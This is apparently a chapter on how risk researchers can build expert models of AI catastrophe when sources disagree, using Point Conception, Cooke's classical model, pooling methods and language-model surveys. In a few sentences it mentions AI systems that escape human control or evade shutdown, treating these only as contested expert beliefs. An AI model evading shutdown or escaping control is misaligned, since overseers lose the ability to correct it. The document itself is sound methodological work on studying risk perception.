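Researchers need a diagram before they can design the interviews, even when they know their sources disagree. Risk analysts faced this problem long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. In the 1970s two California utilities wanted to build a liquefied natural gas terminal at Point Conception, and three organisations estimated how many people an accident there might kill. One worked for the company behind the terminal, another for the state commission that had to approve it, and the third was a federal agency. Stoto (1982), in *What to Do When the Experts Disagree*, used their reports to work out what a policymaker should do with conflicting advice.

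The estimates conflicted partly because the federal agency counted only ship accidents, while the other teams also included the transfer and storage of the gas. Stoto wants experts to agree beforehand on exactly what they are estimating. A panel on AI could do this by specifying the outcome, the deadline and any assumption about the pace of AI progress.

Other differences were scientific. Estimates of how often ships would collide differed widely. All three teams had the same data on small spills, yet two found that a gas cloud would travel further in lighter wind and the third found the opposite. When sources disagree like this, a researcher can build an expert model in five ways.

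### One source, openly justified

The simplest approach is to choose one group, such as alignment researchers, and explain why. The researcher recruits a panel from that group, draws the diagram with them, asks group members outside the panel to check it, and names the group wherever the results appear. The choice of group should be based on the decision the audience faces. For example, a study for voters considering a law on shutdown tests could reasonably rely on people who run such tests.

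A model from one source is also consistent, because every arrow rests on a similar theory of how AI systems behave. Some diagrams require a single set of judgments. *This Is What We Don't Know* points out that a Bayesian network, a diagram with a table of probabilities attached to each box, can express only one expert's judgment at a time. An analyst who consults several experts therefore has to merge their judgments or build several networks.

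Goossens and Cooke observe in *Expert judgement* that any expert's view will suit some interests and harm others, so a decision-maker who relies on one expert can always be accused of taking sides. They don't think disinterested experts would solve the problem, because experts have jobs, mortgages and reputations, and would still disagree without them. Researchers may also overlook their own biases, since people generally think their judgments are less biased than their opponents', according to research cited in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*.

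Kara Morgan and Fischhoff argue that disciplined, transparent risk communication protects agencies from the charge that they spin facts to reach policy goals. A ministry that took its whole model of AI catastrophe from one camp would lose much of that protection. Relying on one source is safer when a researcher only wants to measure how far voters' beliefs differ from those of, say, alignment researchers, without deciding who is right.

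### A pooled estimate

Pooling combines the sources' answers into one. An analyst can take the arithmetic mean, the median or the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers). The table applies all three to the medians of four groups from earlier sections.

| Groups in the pool | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (0.38%), tournament's AI experts (3%) | 1.69% | 1.07% | 1.69% |
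| The same, plus machine-learning researchers (5%) | 2.8% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, tournament's AI experts, summit attendees (25%) | 9.5% | 3.1% | 3% |
| All four groups | 8.3% | 3.5% | 4% |

Pooling estimates protects the analyst from relying on a single one that turns out to be unrealistic. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all the forecasts was more accurate than the typical participant. Stoto prefers the geometric mean for very small risks, where the order of magnitude matters most. If one expert says 1 in 10,000 and another says 1 in 100 million, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 20,000, which barely reflects the second expert's estimate, while the geometric mean is 1 in a million.

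But the table shows that the choice of groups can matter more than the choice of formula. Adding the summit attendees to the first pair raises the arithmetic mean more than fivefold and nearly triples the geometric mean. The last three rows also mix extinction from AI with the broader outcomes in the other two surveys. To prevent this error, Stoto would have the experts agree on a definition.

Even a pool of answers to the same question may match nobody's view. Suppose a coder uses the geometric mean, 1.07%, as the standard and accepts any estimate whose odds are between half and twice the standard's, or about 0.5% to 2.1%. The coder would then mark the typical superforecaster's estimate as too low and the typical AI expert's as too high, although the standard was calculated from their answers.

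The geometric mean has technical problems too. For the third row of the table, the pooled chance of extinction is 3.05%, but the same calculation puts the chance of no extinction at 89.8%. These add up to only 92.9%, so the analyst has to rescale them, which raises the chance of extinction to 3.3%. Pooling individual answers instead of group medians creates a worse problem, because some superforecasters answered exactly zero, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

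Analysts could also weight each group by its size. In the tournament, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the question about 2100, so the weighted mean of their medians is 1.03%. If the group sizes were swapped, it would be 2.35%. Stoto compares this to voting. In his view, there is usually no reason to think that the larger of two schools of experts is more likely to be right. Goossens and Cooke add that the size of a school may reflect how much money its backers have.

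### Why Morgan advises against combining

M. Granger Morgan, one of the founders of the mental models approach, has also spent decades collecting probabilities from scientists. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he regards these probabilities as a possible addition to other evidence for policy. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based partly on that paper, he says it is generally better to show the range of experts' judgments than to combine them. If the experts have very different models of the underlying science, the combined answer may not represent anyone's judgment.

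Pooling experts' estimates of AI catastrophe can hide disagreements as well as blur them. Suppose one expert gives a 3% chance of extinction, almost all of it from systems that escape human control, and another gives 3%, almost all of it from people who use AI to make pathogens. The pooled estimate is 3%, and the two seem to agree, yet they would draw different diagrams of the risk and probably support different laws.

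Averaging ratings of beliefs causes a similar problem. In Field's survey, safety researchers and industry staff each leaned clearly one way on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, but the midpoint of their average ratings is 2.57, which counts as unsettled under the earlier scoring rule.

Morgan also doubts that every subject has experts who can predict it. People may know a lot about a topic and still have little basis for forecasting it, and he thinks this becomes more likely as outcomes depend more on how individuals and societies behave. By that standard, pooling is easier to defend when forecasting next year's test scores than when forecasting how governments would respond to a dangerous AI system.

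### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a form of pooling that answers some of these objections. His classical model gives more weight to experts who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. As Goossens and Cooke explain, the analyst tests the experts with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. Ten questions are enough. For each one, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall in the four ranges these values create 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

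The expert's calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. With n seed questions, the usual measure of mismatch is

2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the expected share of answers in range i and sᵢ is the observed share. A chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom converts this measure into a probability. Suppose that all ten true answers fall between an expert's 5% and 95% values, five on each side of the middle one. That expert scores about 0.55. A second expert is overconfident, and the ranges from lowest to highest contain 3, 2, 3 and 2 of the true answers. This expert scores about 0.014.

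The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off receive no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that makes the combined panel perform best on the seed questions. Calibration dominates the product, so an expert can't gain much by giving narrow ranges that turn out to be wrong.

Analysts have tested the method widely. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe its use during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat and mention a review that cross-validated 33 professional studies, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and checking the result on the others. An article in the environmental and energy policy magazine Resources puts the probability that chance explains the differences in experts' performance at about one in a trillion.

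The method assumes that performance on the seed questions predicts performance on the real one, so Goossens and Cooke want the two to be as alike as possible. In their example, a factory releases a toxic gas. Nobody can practically measure how widely the plume will have spread 50 km away, but people can measure it at 1 km, where much of the same physics applies. Researchers have no similarly close substitute for extinction. Extinction also either happens or doesn't, while the classical model usually deals with quantities such as a distance or a failure rate.

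In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the questions with known answers, so weighting them by accuracy would give them nearly equal weights and keep the pooled estimate close to 1.69%. An analyst who used only the four AI questions might weight each group by the average probability it gave to the actual results, which was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. This is cruder than Cooke's method, but it would raise the estimate to about 2.3%. Using the climate questions instead would lower it.

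None of these calculations helps much in estimating the danger by 2100, because the more accurate participants did not share a particular view of the long-run danger. Performance weighting is more promising for a single box, such as capability gains over the next two years, where the seed questions are nearly the same as the real one. Even in well-understood fields, analysts sometimes decline to use the weights. Goossens and Cooke took part in a large study of nuclear accidents in which analysts calculated performance weights but used equal weights for the official results.

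### Separate models side by side

Researchers can also build one model for each source and score every interview against all of them. They give each group the same outcome, deadline and instructions, so that differences between the diagrams come from the groups' beliefs. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, supports this approach. It treats differences between experts as possible signs of separate schools of thought, and suggests running each judgment separately to see how it affects the result.

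Building two expert models keeps each causal theory whole and shows readers which findings depend on the source. It also takes more work, since two panels must meet and coders must score every transcript twice. The bigger problem is how to divide the experts. Superforecasters disagree with one another by many orders of magnitude, so a single model for all of them would still combine conflicting views. Researchers could instead group experts by the mechanism they expect, whatever their profession. A machine-learning researcher and a superforecaster who both expect people to misuse AI could then work on the same diagram.

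Grouping by theory also makes it possible to use a method that Morgan credits to John Evans and colleagues, who studied whether low doses of formaldehyde cause cancer. Experts judged how likely each of several rival biological models was to be correct. Suppose an AI expert gives a 20% chance to a theory under which extinction has a probability of 15%, and an 80% chance to one under which it has a probability of 0.1%. The expert's overall estimate is

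0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 3.08%.

A second expert may reach 3% by accepting a single theory in which extinction has a 3% chance. A finding that refuted the first expert's more dangerous theory would reduce that expert's estimate to 0.1% but might leave the second's at 3%.

Presenting models side by side can give fringe opinions too much prominence. Stoto suggests reporting one average for each school along with the number of experts who belong to it. He also suggests being suspicious of a position that only one scientist in a hundred accepts. Doubt and concern about AI catastrophe both have far more support than that.

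### Climate change and power-line fields

The founders of the mental models approach also had to deal with disputed science. Their book contains brochures on climate change and on the electric and magnetic fields around power lines, as well as materials on subjects where experts mostly agreed.

Climate specialists disagreed about how much the world would warm, but some lay beliefs conflicted with every specialist's model. One common mistake was to blame warming mainly on the hole in the ozone layer. Communicators could correct this without choosing between high and low forecasts.

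Morgan studied the disputed quantities separately. In 1995 he and David Keith published interviews with climate experts about how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would raise the temperature. The survey of ecologists that Lazo and colleagues had described as a plan became a 2001 paper by Morgan, Louis Pitelka and Elena Shevliakova on how forests would respond to climate change. In later studies, experts estimated the chance that a major Atlantic current would collapse. Keith also addressed this section's question in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996).

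Morgan includes people from every major school of thought in such studies and doesn't try to make the sample representative. This would suit a panel on AI, because nobody knows the right proportions. Interviews with individuals can also reveal disagreement that official documents leave out. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, about two flame-retardant chemicals, notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than those in consensus documents such as risk assessments.

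The dispute over power-line fields was closer to the one over AI, because scientists disagreed about whether the fields did any harm at all. From the late 1980s Morgan and his colleagues recommended "prudent avoidance", which means taking cheap steps to reduce exposure and putting off expensive ones until the evidence improves. People could follow this advice without knowing which scientists were right. Backup generators are a similar measure for an official preparing for an AI catastrophe, because they are useful whatever causes a power cut. Voters have fewer such options, since a law that slows AI development is expensive if the sceptics are right.

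### A model of causal structure only

If sources disagree mainly about probabilities, researchers can leave the numbers out. They can combine the boxes and arrows that each source proposes in one diagram and mark every arrow that some source rejects. This diagram could have served both camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and it suits the mental models approach, which depends more on people's reasons than on their probability estimates.

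However, omitting the numbers doesn't remove the disagreement. Leaving out an arrow is almost the same claim as giving it a tiny probability, so a sceptic who gives extinction a one in a billion chance has no obvious reason to draw the path. Sources can also agree on an arrow but dispute its direction, as the Point Conception teams did about wind speed.

Words are a poor substitute for the missing numbers. Morgan reports an exercise in which members of a science advisory committee to the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the lowest probability that "likely" could cover. Their answers spanned four orders of magnitude. Labeling one arrow in a diagram "likely" and another "unlikely" would therefore give coders little help.

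A combined diagram also makes the public look more ignorant. Suppose an interviewee mentions five of the eight concepts that all sources accept, leaving out three, or 38%. If adding each source's own concepts expands the diagram to 14, she has left out nine, or 64%, in the same interview. Coders should therefore count omissions only against the concepts that all sources share.

### Different sources for different boxes

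The fifth way is to let each source draw the part of the model it knows best. Policy specialists could draw the box for institutional response, alignment researchers could draw the box for failure of oversight, and epidemiologists and grid engineers could cover the scale of harm.

In the project described in *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*, medical specialists advised on the bodily systems they knew, and modellers turned their advice into diagrams. Coordinators with some knowledge of both fields helped the two groups understand each other and searched the literature. The World Health Organization divided the work similarly in a study of food-borne disease. According to *Resources*, 74 experts served on 134 panels, which covered different regions of the world and averaged ten members each.

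*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends experts who know the subject over people trained in probability, which suggests choosing specialists rather than superforecasters for most boxes. According to the same paper, almost none of the choices in this field have good evidence behind them. Experts also need a way to decline questions. Participants in the flame retardant study could report very low confidence but couldn't say that a question was outside their expertise, and they considered the difference very important.

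When a model combines parts from different experts, the main danger is that the parts won't fit together. Stoto found that the Point Conception teams had probably defined a "collision" differently, because teams with high estimates of collisions tended to have low estimates of spills after a collision. He therefore multiplied the two estimates and compared only the chance of a spill. If alignment researchers and policy specialists had different ideas of what counts as a failure of oversight, their parts of the model would fit together just as badly.

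Separate experts can also overlook a common cause. The Point Conception models treated ship collisions and the spread of gas as independent, but fog makes collisions more likely and lets gas clouds travel further. For AI, rapid progress might do what fog does. Suppose rapid and slow progress are equally likely, with these chances of failure:

| | Oversight fails | Institutions then fail to respond in time | Both fail |
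|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Slow progress | 4% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Average | 22% | 30% | 10.2% |

If an analyst asks one group for the average chance that oversight fails and another for the average chance that institutions fail, the analyst would multiply their answers, 22% and 30%, and get 6.6%. The true figure is 10.2%. Both groups' answers are correct, and the error comes from the analyst multiplying them.

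Whoever combines the sources is in effect another source. Stoto warns that the way analysts combine the details often matters more than the details themselves. He suggests checking a detailed model against a broad judgment of whether its result is reasonable. He also suggests being especially suspicious of very small probabilities, because something the builders left out can easily outweigh them. Superforecasters could provide this check, since they are used to judging whole events. Whoever builds the model should also publish who drew each arrow between boxes.

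### Language models as a stand-in source

A researcher without the time or money for a panel might ask AI systems instead. Kauk spent around $35 on about 3,330 queries to language models, whose median estimate was 10%. The models' answers varied a fifth as much as those of the machine-learning researchers who had answered the same question.

The models probably echo published surveys, so their narrow spread is less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had reached their views independently. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and more models may have drawn on such sources without citing them. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* points out that advice from highly correlated sources is unlikely to make forecasts more accurate.

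The answer also depends on which systems the researcher asks. After adjusting for other differences, Kauk estimated that a typical model's answer rose from 7.0% for the cheapest systems to 13.2% for the most expensive. The standard deviation of answers fell from 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 5, 2026 to 3.4 among later ones. Newer systems might agree more because they understand themselves better, but Kauk points out that they may just share more training data or similar alignment methods. Researchers could test this by training a system without published estimates and asking it again.

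If 10% were the scoring standard, a coder who allowed a twofold difference in odds would mark the median machine-learning researcher's 5% as too optimistic, because the odds at 10% are 2.1 times those at 5%. The causal structure would also be narrow. Kauk asked the models to choose the main cause of a catastrophe from a list of four, and they almost never chose malicious use, while most of the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2023 were seriously concerned that AI would help dangerous groups make weapons. The questions differ, but a diagram drawn from the models' answers might have no path for misuse.

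Language models can still help at an earlier stage. A researcher could ask several of them which arguments and pathways are missing from a draft diagram, then keep only those that a specialist or a publication supports. The diagram would then rest on sources that readers can check.

### A procedure for scoring beliefs

Each of the five ways leaves the coder with a problem when sources conflict. The safest solution is to combine two of them by building separate models and calling a belief a misconception only where the models agree. An analyst can do this in six steps.

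1. Choose the audience, the final outcome and its deadline, and give every source the same wording.
2. Select sources that cover the main causal theories, and publish the list and the scoring rule before the interviews. Goossens and Cooke argue that people who commit to a method in advance can't reasonably reject it later just because they dislike the result.
3. Remove value judgements from the scoring, and split statements that mix a value with a fact.
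4. Score every lay belief under each source separately.
5. Call a belief a misconception only if every source contradicts it. Call it contested if the sources give it different labels, and unsettled if none of them has a firm view.
6. Report the share of labels that change with the source.

The last figure is the share of scored beliefs that receive different labels. In Field's survey, for example, five of the nine statements are predictions without an obvious value judgement. Under the earlier cut-offs, the labels for four of these five (80%) vary among safety researchers, academics and industry staff. The fifth, that AIs will be tools without goals of their own, is unsettled for all three groups, so none of the five counts as a misconception under the rule.

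The analyst can still find errors with this rule. With a twofold tolerance, the 15% from the earlier US survey is too high by the estimates of both the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts, while the college graduates' 2% is contested. Adding a group of alignment researchers who gave a high answer to the tournament's question might make the 15% contested as well, so the analyst should choose the sources before seeing the results.

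Readers also need to know how the researchers obtained each model. The report should disclose:

- how the researchers recruited the experts, and how many declined or dropped out
- how many people in each group answered each question, since one person's answer can change a label in a group of seven
- the exact wording, including whether the question asked for a percentage or for odds
- who paid for the study and who employs or funds the experts
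- the dates on which the experts answered

A finding might then read: "40% of respondents thought people could always turn off a dangerous AI system. Alignment researchers rejected this, and other machine-learning researchers were divided." This is longer than saying that 40% of the public held a misconception, but an official who reads it won't mistake a dispute among experts for public ignorance.

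### Can a poorly informed group block a correction?

One objection is that the rule gives every source a veto. Suppose alignment researchers have good evidence that people can't always turn off a dangerous system, but academics who have never looked at the evidence disagree. Under the rule, the belief that people can always turn it off would count as contested, and the public might keep believing something comforting but false. Tobacco companies exploited a similar weakness by presenting the link between smoking and cancer as an open question. Adding sources makes the problem worse. If four sources each have a 90% chance of recognising a real error, and their mistakes are independent, all four will recognise it only 66% of the time.

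The objection is right about claims that evidence can settle, such as whether a law allows a government to withdraw a product. The analyst should score these against the record and ignore the vote. The rule should apply only to claims that the available evidence can't settle.

For those claims, a group should have a say only if its members know the relevant evidence. Seed questions could test this, for example by asking what happened in published experiments on shutdown and monitoring. Members who say a question is outside their expertise shouldn't be counted, because their uncertainty isn't a reason to doubt anyone else. An informed group that rejects a correction would still block it.

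The test has to measure knowledge without measuring agreement. Alignment researchers could write a test that only people who share their assumptions would pass, and sceptics could do the same. Members of both camps should therefore write the questions together, and the analyst should publish the labels with and without the people the test excludes.

Field's data suggest that this would weaken the opposition without removing it, since 15% of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well still thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI. That belief would count as contested if a dissenting minority of 10% is enough to block a correction, and as a misconception if it takes 20%. Stoto's example of one scientist in a hundred doesn't settle which threshold is right, so the analyst has to choose one in advance and show how the results change under others.

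The veto also applies only to the label. A communicator can still tell people that researchers who study shutdown think a capable system might evade it, explain their evidence, and add that other specialists doubt it. Some people will take the warning less seriously than they should if the alignment researchers are right, but the communicator won't have called a sound belief a mistake if those researchers are wrong.
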